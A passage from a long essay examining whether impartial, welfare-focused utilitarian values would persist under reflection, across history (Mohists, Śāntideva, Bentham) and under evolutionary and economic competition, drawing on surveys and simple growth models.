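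All of these experiments concern willingness to sacrifice someone, and Patil and colleagues say they did not directly study impartial beneficence. The best available figure for impartial beneficence is its correlation of 0.06 with enjoying effortful thought, shown in the table above. Given the sample size, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.06 and 0.18. So people who like thinking are not much more impartial than people who don't, though people who like thinking don't necessarily do it well.

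Sympathy is a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.33. This fits Shah's suspicion that empathy is a large part of why any humans are utilitarians. It doesn't prove him right, because people may describe themselves as more sympathetic after deciding to care about everyone.

A change in impartial beneficence might also change judgements about sacrifice, or the other way round. Kahane and colleagues found a weak link between the two in their sample of 282, where more impartial people rated the sacrifices in moral dilemmas as somewhat less wrong (a correlation of −0.21). *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on these dilemmas, wrongly says that they found no reliable link. Some of the same researchers had found no link in earlier work. Kahane and colleagues suggest that wording may explain the difference, since the earlier dilemmas asked what "you" should do and the later ones asked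 about someone called Adam.

### Reasoning from behind a veil

Another way to encourage reflection is to make people ignore their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous, in which you choose principles for a society without knowing who you will be in it, so you can't favour yourself.

The veil of ignorance seems to support pushing the man in the footbridge case. If you are equally likely to be any of the six people, you have a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes him, and a one in six chance if nobody does. This reasoning uses impartiality to argue for instrumental harm, although most people treat the two attitudes separately.

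However, the device doesn't lead every careful thinker to utilitarianism. Rawls thought people behind the veil would refuse to gamble with their basic interests and would protect whoever ended up worst off. Others think they would maximize their expected wellbeing, which leads to a utilitarian conclusion. The two sides disagree about how much risk it is reasonable to take, and being ignorant of your own position doesn't settle that question.

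The answer also depends on who is behind the veil. Take the first section's two populations, of ten billion people at level 8 and a hundred billion at level 1. If you are certain to exist, you should choose the smaller population and live at level 8. But suppose a hundred billion possible people are behind the veil, and those who never exist count as level 0. Choosing the smaller population then gives you a one in ten chance of existing and an expected level of 0.8, while choosing the larger one guarantees you level 1. The first version of the veil supports the average view and the second supports the total view. Someone who wants to use the veil to decide whether to fill galaxies with happy people therefore has to decide first whether merely possible people are behind it.

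The same is true of animals and digital minds. If you might turn out to be a pig, you will choose different rules for farms. But whether a person includes pigs behind the veil depends on whether they already care about pigs.

### When the order of the questions matters

The order in which ordinary people consider moral dilemmas affects their judgements, and experiments have found such effects in professional philosophers too. Training and reflection don't reliably remove them. This counts against the idea that people can discover what they really value by reflecting, because the order of the cases ought not to change what they discover.

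Small effects of this kind could have large consequences for someone who tries to be consistent. Suppose twins start with the same attitudes. One first considers a case in which she could save a drowning child by ruining her shoes, and decides that what matters is how much good you do. The other first considers a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and decides that what matters is respecting people's rights. The next week they swap cases. Each now has a principle to defend, so the first makes an awkward exception for the surgeon and the second makes one for the child. After some years of this, they might hold quite different theories despite having read the same cases.

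Nobody has followed real twins in this way, and the effect could fade, because people often return to earlier cases and someone who knows about order effects can deliberately consider the cases in a different order. But the possibility that the effect lasts is a reason not to assume that a person who reflects was bound to reach the conclusion she did.

### Where years of philosophy leave people

Moral philosophers reflect on these questions for years, far longer than the hour or so that an experiment lasts. Kahane and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 81 people who worked or studied in moral philosophy, with an average of about eight years in the subject. In this group the correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was 0.75, compared with 0.14 among the public.

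The two attitudes may be highly correlated for reasons other than reflection. The researchers deliberately recruited from organisations that lean towards utilitarianism and from others that lean against it. A sample that combines committed utilitarians with conservative bioethicists should show a high correlation even if nobody in it has ever changed their mind. The correlation was also almost as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior people (0.78), and years spent in philosophy had no clear relationship with either attitude. Students may learn early on that utilitarianism includes both attitudes, and then accept or reject them together.

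A much larger survey in 2020 went to 7,685 professional philosophers who publish in English or work in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. About 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, compared with 32 per cent for deontology and 37 per cent for virtue ethics. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 21 per cent chose only consequentialism.

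A consequentialist might care most about beauty, and a virtue ethicist might think that a good person wants everyone to be happy, so the percentage of consequentialists doesn't tell us how many people have cosmopolitan utilitarian values. The question about wellbeing is more useful. Only 13 per cent favoured hedonism or a similar view on which only experience matters, while 19 per cent favoured the satisfaction of desires and 53 per cent favoured an objective list. Most objective lists include happiness, so these results count against pure hedonism but not against the looser aim of much good experience and little bad.

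Philosophers' answers about the experience machine are even less favourable to hedonism. The machine, which Robert Nozick imagined in the 1970s, would give you whatever experiences you wanted for the rest of your life while you floated in a tank. You would think you were writing a great novel or making friends. If a life were good only because of how it felt, and the machine's experiences felt better than yours, you would be better off inside. In the survey, 13 per cent of philosophers said they would enter the machine and 77 per cent said they would not. Specialists in value theory were a little less willing to enter than other philosophers.

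A hedonist can explain some refusals to enter the experience machine. You might not trust the machine, or might not want to abandon your children. A utilitarian could refuse because she can do more good outside, even if she would be happier inside. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. To test whether this explains your refusal, imagine learning that you have been in a machine all along and that your real life is slightly less pleasant. If you would rather stay, you may have refused the machine because you didn't want your life to change.

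These explanations weaken the 77 per cent figure as evidence against hedonism, but I doubt they account for all of it. Many people say they want to do things and not just have the feeling of doing them. If they still wanted this after much longer reflection, they might use their share of the universe for lives in contact with reality, even if simulated lives would contain more pleasure.

Philosophers' views on animals are more encouraging for hedonists. About 45 per cent of the philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and the younger ones were more likely to favour veganism. In a separate study, 60 per cent of ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers. Studying ethics may make people care more about animals, or people who care about animals may be more likely to study ethics.

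### When the same philosophers answered twice

Some of the respondents had also taken part in 2009, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. This is how they answered the question about ethical theory, counting only those who chose a single view:

| Answer | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Deontology | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0 | 18.7 |
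| Anything else | 31.8 | 36.8 |

Support for consequentialism fell by 5.7 percentage points between 2009 and 2020, partly because the 2020 survey made it easier to choose several answers, so fewer people chose just one. To correct for this, the researchers compared each theory with the average of the three. Consequentialism was 6.7 points above the average of 22.7% in 2009 and 2.6 points above the average of 21.1% in 2020, so the corrected loss is about 4 points.

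The same people also became less willing to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, with the proportion in favour falling from 75 to 67 per cent. Eleven more years of professional philosophy evidently didn't make this group more utilitarian. But in a comparison of similar departments, which includes newly hired philosophers, consequentialism lost only about half a point after correction. The surveys didn't ask the same people twice about wellbeing or the experience machine, so we don't know whether philosophers have become more or less hedonist as they have aged.

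Most of the changes among the repeat respondents were small, which the researchers took as a sign that philosophers don't often change their views. But the total can change little even when many people switch views in opposite directions, and the amount of switching matters enormously in the long run.

Suppose 25 per cent of a group hold some value, and ten years later 24.5 per cent do. This could happen because 2 per cent of the holders gave the value up and nobody else adopted it. If that continued, the value would eventually disappear. The same fall would occur if 20 per cent of the holders gave it up, a loss of 5 percentage points, while 6 per cent of the others adopted it, a gain of 4.5. But if these rates continued, the proportion would settle at 6/(6 + 20), or about 23 per cent, whether nobody or everybody in the group held the value at the start.

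Surveys that follow individuals can tell these cases apart by counting the people who changed in each direction, but they can't show that people will keep changing at the same rates. Someone who has thought for a thousand years may have run out of new arguments and stopped changing her mind, or she may have found an argument no human has yet considered.

### From an hour to a million years

Short experiments can still provide evidence that a little careful thought doesn't make most people impartial. If it did, psychologists and ethics teachers would probably have noticed. The surveys suggest that a career in philosophy doesn't make most people impartial either. Well-informed people still disagree about consequentialism after decades of argument, and most of them reject hedonism.

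We can't learn much from either kind of evidence about people who could think far longer and better. A person in an experiment has the same memory and emotions after the hour as before it, and the same reputation to protect. So does a professor after thirty years, and she may also have written books defending her earlier opinions. In the simulated reflections that Forethought imagines, someone could find out which of her conclusions depended on the order in which she met the cases, and how she would feel about pigs if she understood exactly what it was like to be one.

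Better conditions might strengthen her concern for experience, particularly if sympathy sustains it and ignorance of other minds limits it. They might also weaken it. A longer life would give her more time to explain her sympathy away, and if she could edit her own emotions, she might decide that other people's pain is a distraction. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because their participants could neither extend their lives nor edit their emotions.

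## Have such values lasted across lives, generations and centuries?

Barnett told Shah that utilitarianism "did not really culturally exist 500 or 1000 years ago", so it may be quite fragile. If so, today's utilitarians should worry about their own grandchildren's values as well as those of AI systems. Shah agreed that future people who delighted in war and enslaved their enemies would be bad by his standards, but he expected future humans to share enough of his background to keep many of his values.

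Barnett's evidence is about when the idea began, not whether it lasts. Calculus is also less than 500 years old, but mathematicians have kept it since Newton and Leibniz independently developed it. A value has less protection than calculus, because abandoning it doesn't cause engineering failures. Still, we can test whether a value persists by looking at people who held it and what happened next. Two such cases are more than 1,000 years old.

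### A Chinese school that disappeared

Mo Di, known as Mozi or "Master Mo", taught in China in about 430 BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, his school developed the world's earliest form of consequentialism. The Mohists judged customs and policies by whether they benefited all the world. They pointed out that a custom can be ancient and wrong, giving the example of a country where people supposedly ate their first-born sons and thought it proper.

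The Mohists' best-known doctrine was inclusive care, the view that people should regard others' states, families and lives as they regard their own. They argued that it would have good results, since a ruler who cared about the neighbouring state as much as his own would never invade it. But they compared inclusive care only with despising and injuring outsiders. Someone who cares a little about strangers and far more about her children won't injure strangers either, so the argument supports some concern for everyone, but not equal concern.

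In practice the Mohists asked for less than equal treatment. Later members of the school held that people should care equally for everyone but help those closest to them first. The Mohists also saw the good as wealth, a large population and social order, and said little about happiness. In one passage they tell anyone who hopes to become a sage to eliminate joy as well as sorrow. A Mohist civilisation might fill a galaxy with well-fed, orderly families, which a hedonist would value only if the families enjoyed their lives.

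In the fourth and third centuries BCE, no school in China had more influence than the Mohists. They belonged to disciplined groups, paid contributions and faced expulsion if they neglected their duties. Some were experts in defending besieged cities. The movement declined after the Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BCE and disappeared within about two centuries. Most of Mozi's book survived only because someone copied it into a collection of Daoist scripture.

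The Mohist school's disappearance is weaker evidence against the value than it seems, because unification ended the demand for siege experts and Confucians had already adopted much of the idea of concern for everyone. The Confucian Gongsun Hong, for example, explained benevolence as benefiting people and caring for them inclusively, without partiality. Extreme thrift, plain funerals and hostility to music remained distinctively Mohist, but few people wanted them. Most ancient critics attacked the thrift and the funerals, although Mencius said that inclusive care amounted to renouncing your own father. So the value outlived the school mostly in a loose form that didn't require equal concern for everyone.

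### A Buddhist monk's version

Śāntideva, an Indian monk who wrote some time before 763 CE, came much closer to the modern view. He described the duties of a bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to become a Buddha for the sake of all beings. A bodhisattva fails, he wrote, if she stops trying, even for a moment, to end all present and future pain of all sentient beings and to bring about all their present and future happiness. She must also accept a small pain to prevent a great one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* suggests that this may be the first clear statement of utilitarianism, about a thousand years before Jeremy Bentham's.

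He also argued for it. Other people dislike suffering as much as I do, so he asks what is so special about me that I should protect only myself. I might answer that my future pain will be mine. Śāntideva replies that a pain in the foot doesn't belong to the hand, yet the hand protects the foot. He thinks a person is only a series of physical and mental events, just as an army is only its soldiers. He concludes that if no self owns the suffering, there is no reason to prevent some of it and ignore the rest. Parfit's view of personal identity is similar, so the two traditions share part of the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

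Scholars disagree about whether Śāntideva was a utilitarian. Charles Goodman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, is a leading defender of the view that he was. In *Consequentialism, Agent-Neutrality, and Mahāyāna Ethics*, Goodman (2013) points out that Śāntideva also wanted compassionate people to break Buddhist moral commitments when this would produce good results. In a debate at Princeton that Amod (2022) shared online, Goodman argued for the utilitarian reading, and Amod argued that Śāntideva was a eudaimonist, someone who bases ethics on what makes a life flourish. *On the Classification of Śāntideva's Ethics in the Bodhicaryāvatāra* (Harris 2015) takes up the same question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* lists Harris among those who doubt that there is enough evidence to call Śāntideva a utilitarian. It adds that even if Śāntideva was one, we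 can't attribute his view to Buddhists in general. Some scholars think Buddhist ethics is mainly about virtue, and others think no single theory fits it.

Śāntideva never discusses whether you may harm one person to save another from something worse. His examples concern what you yourself should sacrifice, as when he says not to give up your life for someone less compassionate than you are, because the world would lose by it. This is one of the doubts, but it matters less here than it would in a dispute about labels, because cosmopolitan values require only his concern for everyone's pain and pleasure.

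A more serious difference is in what Śāntideva ultimately hoped for. A bodhisattva works to free all beings from the cycle of rebirth. A total utilitarian also wants suffering to end, but she wants many more happy lives as well, and it isn't clear that a universe in which every bodhisattva had succeeded would contain them. She might find that Śāntideva's value had lasted for millions of years and achieved only a small part of what she wanted.

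His writings show how much place can affect whether values last. Buddhism was already declining in northern India when he wrote, and it never recovered there. His great poem seems to have been very influential in Indonesia, but the Buddhist tradition there died out. Chinese readers had a translation of his other major work and mostly ignored it. But in Tibet both works became immensely influential. Tibetan rituals still quote the poem, and the Dalai Lama calls it his favourite religious work. By one old count, eighteen early Buddhist traditions did not follow the bodhisattva path as their main ideal, and only one of them survives.

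So Barnett is wrong if he means that nobody had the idea 1,000 years ago, but he may be right that no culture lived by it. Monks can recite a verse every morning about ending all suffering without ever asking which policy would end the most suffering, much as people in other religions recite that they should love their neighbours.

### How much can independent origins prove?

Mozi, Śāntideva and Bentham almost certainly reached their views independently. The Mohist school had died out about 700 years before Śāntideva wrote, and the first full English translation of the work containing his utilitarian passage appeared in 1922, ninety years after Bentham died. Their starting points also had little in common. Mozi appealed to the intentions of Heaven, Śāntideva to the absence of a self, and Bentham to the needs of law reform.

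This is good evidence that people can reach impartial concern for welfare by several routes. It is much weaker evidence that most people would, because we have counted the traditions that reached the view but not the ones that didn't. Thousands of people in literate societies have written about how to live, and modern scholars have searched their books for anything that looks like a Western theory. Finding the view in three traditions would be impressive if there were only five, but if there were several hundred, it would mean that people reach the view only occasionally.

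Mozi is also weak evidence for convergence on valuing good experience, since he hardly mentions it. Śāntideva is better evidence if Goodman reads him correctly, which is disputed. One school vanished and one text survived because it was carried to another country, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such values persist.

### The line from Bentham

The modern tradition is easier to trace. Bentham published his main statement of utilitarianism in 1789. His friend James Mill brought up his son, John Stuart Mill, to continue the work. Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its most careful Victorian defence in 1874, and a century later Peter Singer applied it to farm animals and poverty in distant countries.

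The younger Mill nearly dropped out of this line of utilitarians. At twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted happened at once, and realised he would not. He was miserable for months. He recovered and remained a utilitarian, but he no longer agreed with Bentham about happiness. Bentham had said that a trivial game was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure, whereas Mill thought some pleasures were better in kind and that it was better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool. Utilitarianism had survived being passed to a single carefully trained pupil, but someone acting on his version would use a galaxy very differently from someone acting on Bentham's.

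About ten generations have now passed the tradition on. Suppose that each generation has the same unknown chance of doing so, and that we start by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes, the probability of at least *m* more in a row is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 10, the formula gives the tradition a 52 per cent chance of lasting another ten generations and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another hundred. In 250 BCE, seven generations after Mozi, it would have given his school a 53 per cent chance of lasting another seven, but the school had probably disappeared by the end of that period. The formula leaves out everything else we know about the two cases. Utilitarians today have printed books, university posts and readers on every continent, so a single change of dynasty is unlikely to end their tradition. But we chose to study Bentham's tradition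 because it survived, so its record looks better than a typical new idea's.

Some utilitarians think their theory has not only lasted but may also be a good guide to where moral reflection leads, because its followers repeatedly reached conclusions that most people accepted only much later. Bentham argued that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. In about 1785 he wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, when England hanged people for it. In 1867 Mill asked Parliament to give women the vote.

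The argument would be stronger if anyone had counted the failures as carefully as the successes. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended despotism over people he considered barbarians, provided it was for their improvement. Bentham spent years promoting a prison in which guards could watch any inmate at any time. He also thought it acceptable to eat animals. People with different theories were ahead of their time too. Quakers, for example, campaigned against slavery on religious grounds before Bentham had published anything on morals.

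Bentham's essay on sex between men also shows how a prediction can come true for other reasons. It wasn't published in full until 1978, eleven years after England and Wales had partly decriminalised what it defended. Most people who now share his conclusion would probably talk about rights or privacy, and few of them share his goal of maximising happiness.

### How impartial are people now?

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) measured impartiality among about 64,000 people in 60 countries that hold 85 per cent of the world's population. Interviewers asked people to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two equally well-off people. Some questions paired a stranger from their own country with someone closer to them, such as a relative, a friend or someone of the same religion. Another paired a stranger from their own country with a stranger from anywhere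 in the world. People couldn't keep any of the money, so their answers measure how they weigh others against one another rather than how generous they are.

On average, people gave 37 per cent to the more distant person. Under a simple model in which each extra dollar matters less the more someone already has, the share that goes to the closer person is

*a*/(*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the weight on the closer person's welfare and *b* is the weight on the stranger's. A split of 63 to 37 therefore suggests that people give those close to them about 1.7 times as much weight as strangers. The averages ranged from around 26 per cent for the stranger in China, India and Israel, a ratio of about 2.8, to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, a ratio of about 1.2.

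About a quarter of people split the money equally every time. This gives some support to the idea that impartiality comes naturally to some humans everywhere, especially since differences between countries account for only 8 per cent of the variation between individuals. But an equal split is a weak test of cosmopolitan utilitarian values, because it costs nothing, involves only people, and could be chosen by someone who doesn't care how many people there are to help.

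Cappelen and colleagues also asked half the respondents to do what they thought was morally right. This hardly changed the answers; the closer person's share fell by 0.6 of a percentage point. Most people who favour their families evidently think it is right to do so, so reminding them of their principles won't make them cosmopolitan.

The survey's results fit poorly with the idea that education and wealth make people impartial. Graduates were more impartial than non-graduates in rich Western countries, but less so in poorer countries. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial than people in poor ones, though the correlation of −0.24 could be due to chance. This relationship came entirely from choices between people in the same country. National income made no difference to choices between a compatriot and a foreigner.

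Many people who gave more to the stranger seem to have misunderstood the question or had their answers recorded backwards, since they were less likely than others to have helped a stranger recently. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reversed the answers of about 7 per cent of respondents. Most results stay the same without the correction. With the correction, people who had lived under democracy for longer appeared more impartial than others of the same age and country, but that link is not statistically significant in the raw data.

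### Do people keep their values as they age?

Older people were less impartial in the survey. The share for the more distant person falls by 4.7 percentage points between the ages of 20 and 80. One obvious explanation is that each generation is more impartial than the last and stays that way. If so, and if the trend continued at the same pace, the average would rise from 37 per cent to an even split in about 165 years. The other obvious explanation is that people become less impartial as they get older, in which case the average would stay the same as new generations replace old ones. The survey was done only once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

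Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, so they can show whether individuals keep their values. Psychologists generally find that adults' values change slowly, in the sense that people who care more than their peers about tolerance and the welfare of all usually still do some years later. But everyone could become less caring together without changing this ranking. It is also hard to infer stability over a lifetime from stability over a few years. Suppose the correlation between people's scores five years apart is 0.7, an invented figure. If each five-year change is independent of the one before, the correlation after forty years will be 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, and hardly any of the original ranking will remain. If the correlation is below 1 only because of careless answers and bad moods, and people's underlying outlook doesn't change, it could still be 0.7 after forty years.

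The scale that psychologists usually call "universalism" also covers protecting nature, so a consistently high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone has cosmopolitan utilitarian values.

Effective altruism, the movement whose forum hosted Barnett and Shah's discussion, is a closer test, since many of its members want to help others as much as possible wherever they are. Surveys can overstate how many stay, because people who leave mostly stop answering them. For example, if 1,000 people had joined five years ago and 400 were still active, a survey that reached nine in ten of the active members and one in ten of the others would get responses from 360 people who stayed and 60 who left. Retention would appear to be 86 per cent when it was actually 40 per cent.

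Even a perfect count would measure membership, not whether people still hold the value. A woman who stops attending meetings after her second child may go on giving a tenth of her income to charity for forty years, while a man who has lost all interest in strangers may stay because his job and his friends are in the movement. People also tend to join when they are young and unusually enthusiastic, so some of them would become less enthusiastic even if their values were as stable as anyone else's. The movement dates from around 2010, so we can't yet know what becomes of its members in old age.

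### Has the world been moving towards these values?

Over the last few centuries, most societies have abolished slavery, given women the vote and come to regard democracy as the normal form of government. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, as evidence that as societies grow richer, their values broadly shift from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. If people changed because they became wiser, we might expect their descendants to become wiser still.

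However, the survey's two scales are mostly about religion, authority, trust and personal freedom. A country can change a lot on both without its citizens caring any more about foreigners or animals, and the results of Cappelen and colleagues suggest that this may have happened. Calling the change progress is also unreliable, because the process we are judging gave us our values, and we would approve of its results wherever it had led.

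Forethought suggests three other explanations, none of which gives much reason to expect the change to continue. The first is that liberal values spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. The second is that liberal values help industrial economies grow, in which case they may fade when human labour no longer matters to growth. The third is pressure to conform. Britain pushed many countries to give up the slave trade. Trade and the fear of war also give countries reasons to adopt one another's standards, or at least to pretend to, as dictatorships do when they hold elections.

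These explanations could all be partly true, and nobody can rerun history to separate them. The survey by Cappelen and colleagues gives the economic one some support. Impartiality was lower in countries with close extended families and a history of irrigation farming, both of which reward people for cooperating with relatives and neighbours. That suggests how people make a living affects how widely they care, even though wealth apparently does not. It would also mean that impartiality could shrink again if the economy came to reward loyalty to a small group.

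The record is also mixed by utilitarian standards. Forethought points out that families have become much smaller, which looks like a huge loss on the total view. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people today, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Someone who cares about average wellbeing wouldn't count this as a loss. Forethought also lists mass imprisonment and excessive caution about new medicines and nuclear power, but accepts that a utilitarian could dispute every item on its list.

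The harm from factory farming is the hardest to dispute. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 farmers were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year in them. Most were chickens, which usually live for about six weeks. If all the animals lived that long, about 8 billion would be alive at any time, or roughly one for each human. The average improvement in human lives since 1900 may well outweigh the misery of one caged or crowded bird, but a cosmopolitan has to work out whether it does before calling the century a success.

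Forethought thinks slavery and farming contrast because enslaved people, like women and workers, could protest, strike and argue for themselves. Much of the progress of the last two centuries came from these groups doing so. Chickens can't do this, people who don't exist yet can't complain that nobody created them, and engineers might design digital minds that never object to how they are treated. Cosmopolitan utilitarians care about all of these beings, but the method that won most past victories won't work for any of them.

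## Can holders of these values survive competition, and do they need to be many?

Over several centuries, small differences in how many children people have, how many converts they win or how much money they make can change a society's values more than any argument does.

### How selection works on values

In a hypothetical valley of a hundred farming families, ten give part of every harvest to hungry strangers. Children usually do as their parents did, and families that keep the whole harvest can feed more children. If those families leave 10 per cent more descendants in each generation, the share of families that give falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent in ten generations, even though nobody has argued against generosity. Selection requires only that people's values vary, that values are passed on in some way, and that groups with different values grow at different rates.

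People can pass on their values without having children. Benedictine monks, for example, have kept their order going for nearly 1,500 years by recruiting. *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, by the economist Robin Hanson, explains that theorists of cultural evolution expect people to take their values from "cultural ancestors", whom they choose using a few simple biases, such as a tendency to copy whoever seems successful. Selection then acts on the people and communities that made those choices.

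Utilitarians probably depend on recruitment too. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) cites a study in which university-educated women had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Hutterite women, whose Protestant sect opposes birth control, had nine children on average. A childless utilitarian professor can still pass on her values to many people, but only if others keep having children and let them read her books.

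Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the group grows, whether by births or conversions, and *f̄* is the average rate for the whole population. Only relative growth affects a group's share, so a group that doubles in size still loses share if every other group triples.

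### Generosity towards one's own side

Unselfish people can do well in this kind of competition if their generosity helps their group beat others. Suppose one band of 100 people contains 80 helpers and 20 shirkers, and a neighbouring band contains 20 helpers and 80 shirkers. In both bands, shirkers leave 10 per cent more descendants than helpers. But the first band works together better, takes some of its neighbour's land and grows to 150 people, while the second shrinks to 50. The helpers' share falls slightly within each band, from 80 to 78 per cent and from 20 to 19 per cent, but rises from 50 to 63 per cent across both bands.

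Some evolutionary theorists think human generosity spread partly through fighting between groups. If so, the trait that spread was parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for insiders combined with hostility to outsiders. Someone who fed her own band and a rival band equally would have strengthened the people competing for her land. The theory is hard to test because nobody knows how often prehistoric bands fought or how much the losers lost. But it would explain why sympathy is common and impartiality much rarer. It also gives cosmopolitans a reason not to assume that whatever produced human kindness will go on to produce cosmopolitan values.

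### Minds that work and never play

Competition could become much harsher among emulations, since they could copy themselves almost instantly. Bostrom describes two ways this might go badly. In one, emulations hire specialists for parts of their own thinking. An emulation might buy its arithmetic from a company that does nothing else, then its use of language, and finally its decisions about its personal life. Those that keep doing all their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy might end up full of clever modules, with no conscious minds. In the other, minds remain conscious, but the most successful ones work intensely at dull tasks without a break and have no use for jokes, music or friendship.

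For a hedonist, the second world could be even worse than the first if its workers were miserable.

Play has survived so far, but Bostrom doesn't think we can rely on that continuing. Humans dance and tell jokes partly to advertise qualities that others can't observe directly, as a peacock does with its tail. Emulations wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities. Most humans today can also afford some leisure because the economy has grown faster than the population. If a population could double in days, it would soon outgrow the economy, and average income would fall close to the cost of staying alive.

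Minds that enjoy life could lose this competition without dying out. They might keep everything they own and still control an ever smaller fraction of the world's resources, even if their wealth grew only slightly more slowly than their competitors'. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One group's wealth grows at 2 per cent a year, while the other spends a little more on enjoyment and its wealth grows at 1.9 per cent. After about 4,700 years, the second group will own 1 per cent of the total.

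Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He argues that if evolution does lead to one of them by default, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent it. A singleton could tax the outsourcing of thought and subsidise minds that enjoy themselves, whereas a single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might also be a permanent tyranny.

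### When selection is weak

Hanson has almost the opposite worry. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that selection between cultures has become too weak to keep them healthy. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one drifted into customs that didn't work, its neighbours soon replaced it. Now, he thinks, elites everywhere share one culture, cultures hardly ever die, and activists keep changing the shared culture for reasons unrelated to whether it can sustain itself. He considers falling birth rates the most plausible sign of the damage.

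Cosmopolitan values may have benefited from this weak selection, since people find it easier to care about foreigners and animals when they are rich and at peace. But Hanson expects that, if present trends continue, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim will dominate the world within a few centuries. They have been doubling about every twenty years, and a group of a million that kept doubling at that rate would pass eight billion in 260 years. This is a bold extrapolation, because the group would have to keep nearly all its young people and find somewhere for them to live. Hanson also thinks that such groups would eventually become rich and peaceful and start to drift too. Cosmopolitan values might then get another chance, if the books describing them had survived.

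### The case for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Animals evolved narrower drives because they can't plan backwards from distant goals or choose what their young will value. If future agents could do both, Christiano thinks selection would favour patience. Patient people save more, and they may also have more children or use their political influence to shape the next century.

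Suppose patient altruists own 1 per cent of all wealth. Because they spend less of their income, their wealth grows at 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 2 per cent. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.03/1.02 each year, so they own half of everything after *n* years, where

(1.03/1.02)ⁿ = 99.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years. Progress is slow at first, and after a century the altruists still own less than 3 per cent.

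The result depends heavily on whether the altruists' heirs share their values. Over a generation of thirty years, faster growth raises the altruists' wealth by 34 per cent relative to everyone else's. If more than about a quarter of their wealth goes to heirs with other values in each generation, their share of total wealth falls despite their saving. If a tenth goes to such heirs in each generation and the altruists win no converts, they need about 900 years to hold half of all wealth, and their share never rises above 61 per cent.

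Charitable foundations have a similar problem, because they have to hire staff from the general population, and the staff's values gradually displace the founder's. Christiano expects machines to make passing on values far more reliable, since their makers could choose the next generation's values directly. A commenter objected that people would have to build such machines before their own values had drifted much further, and that machines with stable values might be too inefficient to compete with messier designs. Christiano replied that he was between 50 and 90 per cent confident that people would manage it.

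The calculation also assumes that altruists save their money rather than give it away. Money donated to a malaria charity does a great deal of good, but it no longer earns interest for people who share the donor's values. The altruists also succeed only if nobody taxes away or seizes their growing fortune for nearly five centuries. Forethought points out that patient values won't have time to win if people make the most important decisions about the future soon and those decisions last.

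Patience helps anyone who has it, whatever their aims. Crawford models a population in which altruists with long-term aims start at 1 per cent and grow at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics with long-term aims start at 0.2 per cent and grow at 1.8, and everyone else grows at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent, then falls as the fanatics take over.

Crawford accepts that a fanatical group is unlikely to keep such a lead permanently, but thinks altruists are just as unlikely to always outgrow every fanatical group. Fanatics spread quickly in frightening times and are more willing to seize power, while altruists may be better at cooperating. Christiano is more hopeful about what patient people will want. He expects a mixture of humanity's long-term values to be perhaps 10 times worse than his own, by his own standards, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

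### A race with a finish line

Patience works best if the competition eventually ends. Two neighbouring civilisations might send out self-copying probes to settle other galaxies, one wanting only to spread and the other wanting to create happy people. The second can expand almost as fast if its probes carry instructions to settle everything they can reach before they start creating happy people. Each probe must already carry fuel, machinery and an enormous technical library, so a few extra instructions add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years.

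The race has to stop, because the universe is expanding and probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years. Without that limit, even the second civilisation's delay would eventually leave it with almost nothing. The group that grew at 1.9 per cent lost because it used resources for enjoyment during the competition, whereas this civilisation does so afterwards. Digital copies can also check one another for errors, which makes their instructions far less likely to mutate than genes.

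It would need extraordinary self-control to wait so long, and it would have to defend what it had settled. If the systems that control the probes can suffer, their misery over billions of years counts against the result. Bostrom's scenarios also suggest a danger that minds that had removed their own feelings to compete might no longer see why they should build happy minds.

### Could a minority buy most of what it wants?

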